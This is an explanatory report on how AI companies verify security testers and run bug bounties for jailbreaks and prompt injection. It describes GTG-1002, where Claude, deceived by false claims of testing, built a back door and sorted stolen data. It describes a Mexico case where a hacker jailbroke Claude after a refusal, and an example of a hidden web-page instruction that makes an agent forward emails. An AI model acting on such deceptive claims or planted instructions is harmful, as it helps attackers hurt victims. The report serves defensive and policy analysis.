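Sincere statements can also be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive science because their superiors had not told them what the programme was for. If one of these researchers had described the work honestly to a chatbot, the description would have misled the provider.

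#### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known false claim of authorised testing comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators posed as defensive testers. They targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

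Each of the small tasks the attackers gave Claude looked innocent, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, with several operations a second. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

Speed alone would be poor evidence of malice, because honest testers also automate their work. Claude's actions for the operators are stronger evidence. It created a lasting back door in one victim's system and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. A penetration tester, who breaks into a system at its owner's request to find weaknesses, would have little reason to sort a client's data this way. The operators' claim looked plausible when each task was considered alone, but not when all the tasks were considered together.

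This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what happened on Claude. The company quotes none of the operators' messages and doesn't say how long the deception worked before anyone noticed, so outsiders can't judge whether the cover story was especially convincing or Claude was too easily persuaded.

#### A supposed bug bounty in Mexico

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports a case, disclosed in February 2026, in which an unknown hacker had used Claude against Mexican government agencies since December. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the hacker's conversations with Claude among publicly available evidence of recent attacks. According to Gambit, the hacker told Claude the work was for a bug bounty and asked for a penetration test of the federal tax authority.

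The hacker also asked Claude to delete logs and command history. Claude replied that such instructions "are red flags" because a real bounty hunter has to document the work to report it. This was a good test of the claim because it checked the request against what bounty work requires. A genuine tester could have dropped the instruction or shown that the programme allowed it. The hacker changed approach and eventually got past Claude's safeguards, although Claude still refused some requests during the campaign.

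Anthropic confirmed that the hacker had jailbroken Claude and said it had banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts the hacker had used, but said its models had refused to help. Gambit disputes this, saying ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the agencies' networks. Gambit also estimated that the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes a later report in which Gambit put the number of affected public bodies at nine or more.

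The extent of the theft is less certain than the misuse. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that the hacker had entered its systems. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial interest in an alarming story. Still, the companies' bans support the account of misuse, and the transcript contains a specific false claim of authorisation.

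Even a real record of bounty work doesn't prove that a user is testing in good faith. Anthropic reports that one extortionist, whom it links to the ShinyHunters criminal group, claimed to have collected genuine bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If so, the extortionist could have shown a sceptical reviewer proof of payment from the victims.

### Checking people in advance

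Companies can ask for stronger evidence before someone starts testing. An identity document, a registered business or a history of published work is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. Suppose that 80% of the 475 flagged testers could pass such a check, but only 5% of the 950 attackers could. About 380 testers and 48 attackers would be approved, so testers would make up 89% of the approved group. The other 95 genuine testers would be rejected.

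OpenAI began such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI later added tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now called Daybreak.

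Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. The company also gives participants in its model-safety bounty programme a separate model alias, a name they use to access a copy of its latest model for testing.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bounty alias | People accepted into the model-safety bounty | Free use of the model for authorised red teaming | The classifiers of the live model; Anthropic may keep and use submitted data indefinitely |
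| Anthropic, Defense Access | Verified organisations and individuals, including bounty hunters | Malware analysis, incident response and checking of vulnerabilities | The usage policy, some blocks, and stored data for monitoring, with limited exemptions |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations whose core work includes authorised attacks | Penetration testing and exploit development | The same, plus stricter account security and a limit of 75 users |
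| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, after a review with the US government | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | The same, with managed devices and a limit of 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Usage rules, some blocks, and normal safeguards on the newest models |
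| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised cyber models | Usage rules and some blocks; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Unlike the other programmes, the bounty alias doesn't weaken the safeguards, because participants are testing whether they can defeat the real ones. The alias probably also helps Anthropic's abuse team. Anthropic expects a stream of forbidden biology questions from a participant using the alias, but the same questions from an ordinary account might lead to an investigation. Participants must open their accounts with an address issued by HackerOne, so Anthropic can connect the traffic to someone it has accepted.

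The cyber programmes mostly serve people who want to use a model to test other software. They don't by themselves authorise anyone to attack the model. Daybreak users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full at every tier. A security engineer may therefore be allowed to write exploits with Claude but not to try jailbreaks on it. Neither programme helps researchers who study bias or hate speech.

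Vetted users also have to protect their accounts. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Reduced refusals stay off until the user switches them on. Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber can send requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days. These rules make it more likely that the person using the account is the one the company checked, though they don't reveal that person's purpose.

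#### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has also released one model under two names with different safeguards. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public but blocked it from cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. It reserved Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that secure critical software, under Project Glasswing. Ordinary users could therefore use most of the model's abilities without proving who they were.

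Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement from August. Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches, but they receive only the findings and can't give the model other instructions. A person must approve each patch. Security companies are building similar products on Mythos, and both they and Anthropic monitor whether the model stays within its task.

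This partly avoids the problem of judging purpose, because a list of patches is much less useful to an attacker than unrestricted use of the model. But it does little for testers who need to follow up an unexpected result with more questions. Since October, Anthropic has offered newer Mythos models in all three verification tiers, so an individual with Defense Access can now use one directly, with safeguards suited to that tier.

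### Whom vetting leaves out

The main criticism of vetting is that it favours insiders and large institutions. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, however skilled they are, although OpenAI allows a few exceptions. Freelancers without a company can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. An established testing firm can qualify with one item of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent reference or report.

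Anthropic's system is more open than one that relies on personal contacts, because applicants can at least see the criteria. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that such contacts had helped people get into OpenAI's programmes. A testing firm can also qualify with Anthropic if the public CVE catalogue has recently credited it with finding a flaw. This rewards good work rather than size, but the credit must be in the firm's own name, so even an excellent freelancer would have to join a firm or start one.

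Even people who seem well qualified can fail the checks without learning why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company reports passing the identity check for individual access but being rejected anyway. The researcher says Anthropic had approved a similar application instantly, and suspects a fault in OpenAI's system. One unverified post can't show how often this happens. OpenAI admits that a separate technical error caused it to remove some individual users' access, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

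Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven. That's a reasonable wait, but Anthropic keeps sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither company's published rules provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

The providers answer that without vetting they would have to refuse more requests from everyone. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions have long hindered good-faith security work, and argues that checking identities lets it relax them for more people. It concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anthropic judges that, in biology, programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its most advanced capabilities.

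The companies also have good reason to demand strong security from the people they admit. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal never got access, but a vetted account with weaker safeguards would be an attractive target too. A large company can manage devices and replace keys more easily than a volunteer can, so some of the advantage institutions have comes from real differences in risk.

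Affiliation is still poor evidence of intent. The people behind Anthropic's most worrying biology cases were working scientists, some of them at credible institutions. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, and one had been an intern at a security company. Their credentials might have made them look more trustworthy than a hobbyist with no degree. A verified name doesn't show intent either, but it may deter some misuse because it makes people easier to trace and gives them more to lose.

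Institutional checks are therefore easiest to defend for capabilities that could cause great harm in a single use, such as attacking a power grid. For ordinary malware analysis, a verified identity and continued monitoring should usually be enough, and both companies offer this to individuals. People who want to test the model's own safeguards have fewer options. They can apply to a bounty programme and wait to be accepted, or use an ordinary account and risk losing it.

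## What AI bounty programmes pay for and what they exclude

A company that runs a bug bounty can check a finding against the programme's *scope*, the list of systems, flaw types and methods that the programme authorises and may pay for. It doesn't need to know why the person attacked its model. Someone who finds a serious flaw while playing around may earn a reward if they report it properly, but even a careful tester earns nothing for a month's work on an excluded flaw.

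The largest AI companies' public bounty programmes pay for attacks that harm other users or the company itself, and mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for a few of the most dangerous jailbreaks, but through private programmes with larger rewards and stricter conditions.

### OpenAI's public programme

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, for flaws that could do real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Much of the programme concerns agents, which act for a user, for example by browsing the web or sending e-mails. OpenAI accepts prompt injections in which an attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak private information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's own website at scale. For any other harmful action by an agent,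 the tester must show "plausible and material harm".

Suppose a tester plants a line in a web page that makes an agent forward its user's latest emails to a stranger. If this works on 12 of 20 attempts, the tester has a strong claim. If the line only makes the agent end its summary of the page with a pirate joke, the hijacking is just as successful, but OpenAI would probably pay nothing because it harms nobody.

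The programme also covers ways around OpenAI's account controls, such as evading a ban, getting past checks against automated use or making an account look more trustworthy than it is. These flaws let a banned attacker carry on, though they don't produce forbidden text themselves. Model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning also qualifies. Flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's separate security programme, and staff may move reports between the two. Testers whose work involves the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, must also follow the terms of any third parties involved, because OpenAI can't authorise attacks on their systems.

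OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope. Its examples are a model that uses rude language and one that gives information anyone could easily find with a search engine. Trying to get rude language is a common frivolous test, and OpenAI already excluded it when it launched its security bounty in 2023. The list of unrewarded findings included "Getting the model to say bad things to you", htxt.co.za reported.

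Excluding rude language makes sense. A user who asks for an insult and gets one has not been hurt, and such answers are so easy to produce that even a small payment for each would leave a company with an endless bill. The case for excluding easily found information depends on what the jailbreak adds to what an attacker already has. Google (2023) applied a similar test, ruling out harmful answers that were already available online. OpenAI's wording is better, because information can be online and still be hard to find. A model can also gather scattered facts, correct a reader's mistakes and answer follow-up questions, so even a jailbreak that yields only public facts may help a poisoner more than a search engine would.

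These exclusions apply to serious researchers as well as to pranksters. OpenAI rules out "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which could easily include a university study of how to draw hate speech from a model. It may reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and the researcher can identify specific steps to fix them. A study of bias can often show the harm but can't offer such a fix. A tester who reports that a published jailbreak yields instructions for a toxic gas helps the company but can't expect a reward from this programme.

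### Harm to other users

Microsoft and Google also consider who is harmed. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer AI assistant, excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. This rules out an instruction that a user types to make Copilot reveal the user's own files. The same instruction can qualify if the user hides it in a web page and it makes Copilot reveal a visitor's files.

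Microsoft also excludes leaks of the system prompt and cases in which the model only appears to run code. A language model can write convincing program output without running anything, which can fool an inexperienced tester. Offensive or inaccurate answers don't usually earn a reward either, though people can report them as "AI derived harm" through the same portal. Microsoft applied much the same exclusions to the workplace version of Copilot in a separate bounty, which ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in a live hacking event.

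Rewards for Copilot range from $250 to $30,000, and Microsoft may pay more. The largest go to traditional flaws such as code injection, which makes the service run an attacker's code. The two categories named after a model's inference, "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure", pay at most $8,000. Most of the programme is therefore an ordinary security bounty for a product that contains a language model. Microsoft was once more interested in the chatbot's behaviour. ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* lists bypassing the restrictions on Bing chat's behaviour among the eligible findings. In September 2025 Microsoft removed a category called "model manipulation" from its reward table.

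Google probably pays for the damage a prompt injection does and not for the injection itself, which would explain why accounts of its AI bounty programme differ. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. But *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post comparing several companies' rules, describes rewards for injections that make Google's AI take harmful actions or leak a user's data. One example is a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's assistant do something the recipient never intended.

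Google also pays for reports of attacks that steal a model's parameters. It pays more for flaws in its most important products, so a flaw in Search earns more than the same flaw in the note-taking tool NotebookLM. The top reward is $20,000 before bonuses and $30,000 with them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

A tester may find a flaw that affects two companies' users and earn nothing from either company. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If a tester jailbreaks Copilot through a flaw in the underlying OpenAI model, Microsoft can treat the flaw as OpenAI's responsibility, and OpenAI's public programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

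A company may also decline to pay for an in-scope finding because it is already working on the flaw. Microsoft may withhold rewards for whole categories of flaw while it looks for a broad fix, but its rules don't list the categories, so testers can't know beforehand. Anthropic handled this better in the May 2026 rules for its security bounty. It was reworking how its coding assistant, Claude Code, asks permission before running commands, and warned researchers that it would probably close reports of permission bypasses as duplicates. It's reasonable not to pay 50 people for discovering the same design fault, but testers should be able to find out what is excluded before they start.

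### Private programmes for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty but pays for some of them through its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that defeats its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its most advanced models. Anthropic mainly wants methods that work across a wide range of questions and draw out highly specific information about biological threats.

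OpenAI (2026) runs a similar programme, the Bio Bounty. On 9 July it turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into a permanent private one and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, after which testers had to work on GPT-5.6. A jailbreak that worked only on GPT-5.5 would then no longer qualify, even if people were still using that model.

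Both companies choose who may take part. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires them to have a ChatGPT account already. Anthropic accepts applications at any time and invites successful applicants through HackerOne. According to the forum post, both companies look for relevant experience, so a skilled hobbyist without a track record may not get in. These checks are easier to defend than they would be in a programme about offensive chatbot replies, because the companies are inviting people to extract information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

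#### Why a fixed test helps

Anthropic gives accepted participants in its programme a set of harmful biological questions, and a jailbreak has to get the model to answer them. OpenAI uses a predefined "biosafety challenge", which had five questions in the GPT-5.5 version, according to the forum post. Participants in each programme all attempt the same task, so it is much easier to check whether a claimed jailbreak is universal.

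A tester might submit one method and claim that it gets the model to answer any question about biology. A reviewer would then try the method on each of five questions and compare the answers with notes on what a complete and accurate answer would contain. If the model answers all five fully, the claim holds. If it answers two and refuses the rest, the method works more narrowly than the tester claimed.

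Without a fixed list of questions, a tester could pick one that the model would already partly answer, then present a vague response as a serious failure. Anthropic could also raise its standard after seeing a jailbreak, to avoid paying for it. Fixed questions make both harder, and they let Anthropic repeat the test after a repair and compare the results. Anthropic still decides, by its "sole criteria and discretion", whether the answers reveal enough.

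Anthropic's earlier public challenge shows how much judgement remains. Participants had to get past eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal one. Four teams shared $55,000. Two had used several jailbreaks, one had used a universal jailbreak, and one had used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak. Even when the questions are fixed, someone has to decide how much a tester may change a prompt between questions before it counts as a different jailbreak.

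A short list is also a small sample, so a jailbreak fitted to five questions may fail on a sixth. One that works well for chemical weapons might fail the biology test and earn nothing. The company could even tighten its filters around the test questions alone, and outsiders who can't see the list wouldn't notice. Publishing the questions would solve that problem but would also reveal what the company considers most dangerous. It would be better for an outside evaluator to hold a second, secret set of questions and try successful jailbreaks on it.

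#### Partial awards

Partial awards give testers a reason to report a weakness before their method fully succeeds. If a programme paid only for complete success, a tester whose method got answers to four questions out of five would have good reason to keep trying without reporting it. The company would then hear about the weakness later, or never if the tester gave up.

Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Rewarding accuracy is sensible because a jailbroken model may still give useless instructions. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success. Neither company publishes the amounts for each level of success, so participants can't work out whether to report a partial jailbreak or spend another week on it.

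#### What participants may reveal

Participants in both programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets them say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without its permission, they may not reveal the questions, the models under test, classifier details or other participants' names. They also may not publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

Keeping the questions and working jailbreaks secret is easy to justify when the subject is biological weapons. The ban on describing repaired jailbreaks is more debatable, because other researchers could learn from them and the public could judge how serious they had been. However, a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model, so Anthropic has some reason to want a say in what is published. It could commit to giving permission once it has warned other developers and they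 have had time to respond, but its published terms don't include this commitment.

Google asks for much less. To qualify for a reward, researchers must give the company reasonable notice and time to fix the bug before they publish. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google can ask for less partly because its programme doesn't pay for recipes or the prompts that produce them. The difference affects who takes part, because academics whose careers depend on publications may turn down a private jailbreak programme if its agreement takes effect before they know whether they will have anything to publish.

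People who want to attack safeguards outside these programmes have a few other options. In October 2026 the startup Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards as part of the model's return on 1 July (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). It invites researchers to submit them for review but mentions no reward. Anthropic has no interest in methods for revealing Claude's system prompts, which it publishes itself.

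### The programmes compared

The table lists the main terms of seven programmes. Its figure for the maximum reward in OpenAI's safety programme comes from Quinn's coverage of the launch for the technology site Digit.

| Programme | Eligible finding | Exclusion | Entry condition | Maximum reward | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks, including rude or easily searched answers | Public, through the platform Bugcrowd | $7,500 | Not in the announcement |
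| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass the biology test | Models no longer in scope | Application, ChatGPT account, non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 | Limited by the agreement |
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Jailbreaks, under the 2023 rules | Public, through Bugcrowd | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | No disclosure, under the 2023 rules |
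| Anthropic, model safety | New universal jailbreaks with detailed biological answers | Technical flaws, which go to another programme | Application, HackerOne account, non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Public, through HackerOne | Not in the policy | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
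| Google, AI products | Harmful actions, data leaks, model theft | Jailbreaks and content that breaks policy | Open to outside researchers | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | After reasonable notice |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws of at least moderate severity | Content issues, injections that affect only the attacker | Eligible researchers, using a personal account | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Coordinated disclosure |

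Most of these maximums have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024 and raised this to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the path to AGI*).

Anthropic's programme has become narrower as its rewards have grown. The 2024 version covered chemical, nuclear and cyber risks as well as biological ones, but the current version mainly covers biology. A jailbreak that helps someone make nerve gas may therefore have been more clearly eligible for a reward in 2024 than it is now.

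OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000. The basic maximum for an exceptional finding is still $100,000, and bonuses account for the rest of the new $172,000 maximum. OpenAI pays bonuses for high-quality reports and to regular contributors, who move up through five loyalty tiers. The change matters more for ordinary findings, because the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days. It also plans an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

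None of this money is for jailbreaks or for the agent flaws covered by the safety programme. OpenAI's maximum security payment is about 23 times its maximum safety reward. A single hole in its servers could expose millions of customers, and skilled hunters can sell such holes elsewhere, so the gap doesn't prove that the company thinks safety flaws matter less. Outside researchers will still notice the difference when they choose what to work on next.

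### Is the scope too narrow?

The forum post argues the programmes are a good idea but too limited. It objects to OpenAI's 50% bar, the exclusion of jailbreaks that yield dangerous information, and the lack of public information about which reports the company accepts.

#### The 50% bar

OpenAI's announcement sets the bar only for prompt injections against agents, but the post treats it as a condition for every submission. The post objects that a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. This is true, but OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks however often they work. The post also quotes programme rules under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. The bar may therefore be less strict in practice than the announcement suggests.

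A better argument against OpenAI's test is that an attack can fail it and still harm people. An attacker who plants text where 1,000 agents will read it, and succeeds 10% of the time, hijacks about 100 of them. An attacker with only one target can often try again, and 20 independent attempts with a 10% success rate give an 88% chance of at least one success.

On the other hand, a high bar saves reviewers a lot of work. If an attack succeeds half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. At a success rate of 5%, the chance is only 23%, so the reviewer might reject a real flaw or spend an afternoon trying to reproduce a false one. A report form that records every attempt would ease this problem, and OpenAI could then accept lower success rates for attacks that could do more harm. For example, an attack that empties a bank account on one attempt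 in ten deserves more attention than one that adds a harmless sentence to every summary.

#### Dangerous answers

The companies exclude jailbreaks mainly because jailbreaks are hard to fix. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI argued in 2023 that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because investigating them takes a great deal of specialist research. The forum post quotes OpenAI's current safety programme as saying, similarly, that such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google says it cares about these issues but doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle them, so it asks users to report them through the product.

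Companies have a convincing reason not to pay for every offensive answer, because such a bounty would produce thousands of examples of a problem they already knew about.

The reason for exclusion is much weaker for information that could help someone kill people. OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, even though these can be just as hard to repair. Their private programmes show that a company can set a test, limit who sees it and pay for success. They could do the same for chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. The post goes further and proposes paying whenever a model tries to help with something obviously very harmful, even if its answer is wrong. That goes too far for a public programme, because it would reward people for collecting alarming but worthless answers.

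The post also suggests that applicants without a track record could sign a non-disclosure agreement and demonstrate their skills in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, explaining their strategy as they work. This would suit hobbyists better than a form asking for their affiliation. The test wouldn't reveal a skilled applicant's intentions, so companies might still want to check identities before sharing the biology questions.

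#### Few rewards, little explanation

According to the post, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports under the safety programme, and the average reward listed for the previous three months was $250. Since that was also the minimum, every reward in those months must have been $250. Both numbers may have changed since the post was written, and no other published source confirms them.

The start date is less clear. According to the post, the programme started in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. A private trial might explain the gap. The date matters because six rewards would suggest a very quiet programme if it had been running for a year, but would be less surprising in its first few months. For comparison, htxt.co.za reported 14 vulnerabilities and an average reward of $1,287.50 when OpenAI's security bounty had just begun.

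Even if the figures are right, stinginess on OpenAI's part is only one possible explanation. According to the post, the most likely one is that the company's systems were already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. A low average could also mean that people sent in mostly minor flaws. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many reports OpenAI received, how many it rejected and why.

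The post therefore recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the amounts paid and the dangerous details removed. This would take little effort and would help testers avoid wasting weeks on findings that nobody will pay for. A few people might learn to make weak reports look like the successful ones, but a company that checks whether the attack works should be able to handle this. OpenAI could start with the agent programme, where it can describe the harm and explain its decision without publishing the attacker's text.

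## How reports are judged and low-value ones filtered out

An in-scope finding earns no reward until someone at the company has checked it. *Triage* means sorting incoming reports by validity, severity and ownership. *Low-value reports* are false, duplicate, out of scope or without real impact, and a team busy with them may get to a dangerous flaw too late.

### From submission to appeal

In the earlier example, a hidden line in a web page makes an agent forward its user's emails. A reviewer first checks that the programme covers this agent and that the report includes the hidden line, the model version and a record of the attempts. The reviewer then tries to reproduce the flaw by planting the same line and having the agent read it with access to a test mailbox. If the agent forwards nothing, the report may be false, or the company may have updated the model since then. It therefore makes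 sense to ask for details before rejecting the report.

The reviewer also checks for duplicates, since a bounty usually goes to the first person to report a flaw. Two reports about ordinary software are duplicates if a single patch fixes both. With a language model, two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness or separate ones, and nobody can be sure which until someone tests a fix on both. This uncertainty makes it easier for a company to label a new finding a duplicate.

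Severity depends on how much damage the flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it. The open-source project curl, which makes a free tool for transferring data over the internet, rates flaws on four levels, from low to critical. In *a CVE dispute*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), explains that the project ignores how people use curl when it rates a flaw, because it doesn't know how they use it. An AI company is better placed to take use into account, since it can usually see how many users have connected the agent to a mailbox.

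The report then goes to the team that can fix the flaw, and the company pays the tester and closes the report. On HackerOne, the status a report is closed with also affects the reporter's reputation score. According to *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a "Resolved" report adds seven points, and an "Informative" one, which is useful but needs no security work, adds none. "Not Applicable" subtracts five points and "Spam" subtracts ten.

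A tester who disagrees with a decision may be able to appeal. At curl, Stenberg says, anyone can object to a published assessment, and the maintainers will reconsider if they find the argument convincing. The CVE programme, which catalogues software flaws, has its own appeals process, so if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability, someone else will. Testers have less recourse when Anthropic rejects a jailbreak, because the company has the final say.

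### Weak reports and fabricated ones

Most people who send a low-value report are probably not lying. According to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 described what its maintainers call "just a bug", a real fault that puts nobody at risk. Other reporters describe behaviour that the documentation already warns about. Professionals also send weak findings. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. The project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* described the work.

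A fabricated report contains invented evidence, such as the log of a crash that never happened. It differs from a mistaken report mainly in that the reporter never saw what it describes. Someone who sees a harmless crash and calls it critical has misjudged a real event, and the maintainers may still want to fix the crash.

Language models blur this distinction, because a beginner can ask one to find a flaw, get an invented crash log and send it in good faith. It seems fair to treat this as carelessness, since the sender could have run the code. Stenberg asks reporters to open with a short explanation in their own words, and says those who can't write one don't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also wants a *reproducer*, a script the team can run to trigger the problem.

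When curl ended its bounty, it said it would continue to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted "AI slop", its term for worthless machine-written reports. A ban is understandable after a deliberate lie, but ridicule is harder to defend because the target may be a beginner who believed a model's false output. Stenberg says his reporters include youngsters with little experience. A private warning for a first offence would be kinder and take little time.

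### Flaws that appear only sometimes

When an attack works only part of the time, a few trials can easily give the wrong answer about whether it meets a requirement such as OpenAI's 50% bar. An attack with a true success rate of 40% should fail the requirement, but it has about a 37% chance of working at least five times in ten trials. An attack with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of falling short. With 100 trials, these error rates shrink to about 3% and 2%.

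The number of trials has to be fixed in advance, because a tester who can choose when to stop can make a weak attack look strong. If the true success rate is 40% and the tester runs five sets of ten, there is about a 90% chance that at least one set will show a success rate of 50% or more. A tester who may stop as soon as at least half the attempts have succeeded will eventually reach that point 80% of the time, half of those times on the first attempt. A company could cheat in the same way by stopping after a few failures.

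The tester and the company also need to agree on what counts as a success, such as getting the AI to forward one email or the whole inbox. Each trial should start in a fresh conversation, since earlier messages can affect later answers. A complete log lets the company check that the tester hasn't left out failed trials.

### The DEF CON exercise

At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people took part in a two-day bounty for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and received $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), an account by people who helped run and judge the event. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show only the model's failures.

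Unexpected behaviour counted as a flaw if it fell outside OLMo's stated purpose and scope. Participants therefore had to show that the model contradicted its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims no model could meet. The judges asked whether a finding was important, was supported by the evidence and violated the documentation. They did the quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed.

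Most reports went back to their writers at the first stage, usually because they gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. A single bad answer is weak evidence of how often a model gives bad answers, but many participants came from computer security, where one working attack is normally enough.

To keep people interested, the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts alongside a $500 award for systematic flaws. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the small award, so the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks was frustrated by both the original standard and the later change. After several talks with the judges, he produced systematic evidence and earned a total of $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues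 believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. That is a judgement about one person, but it makes sense to pay beginners while they learn, provided each can collect only a limited number of small awards.

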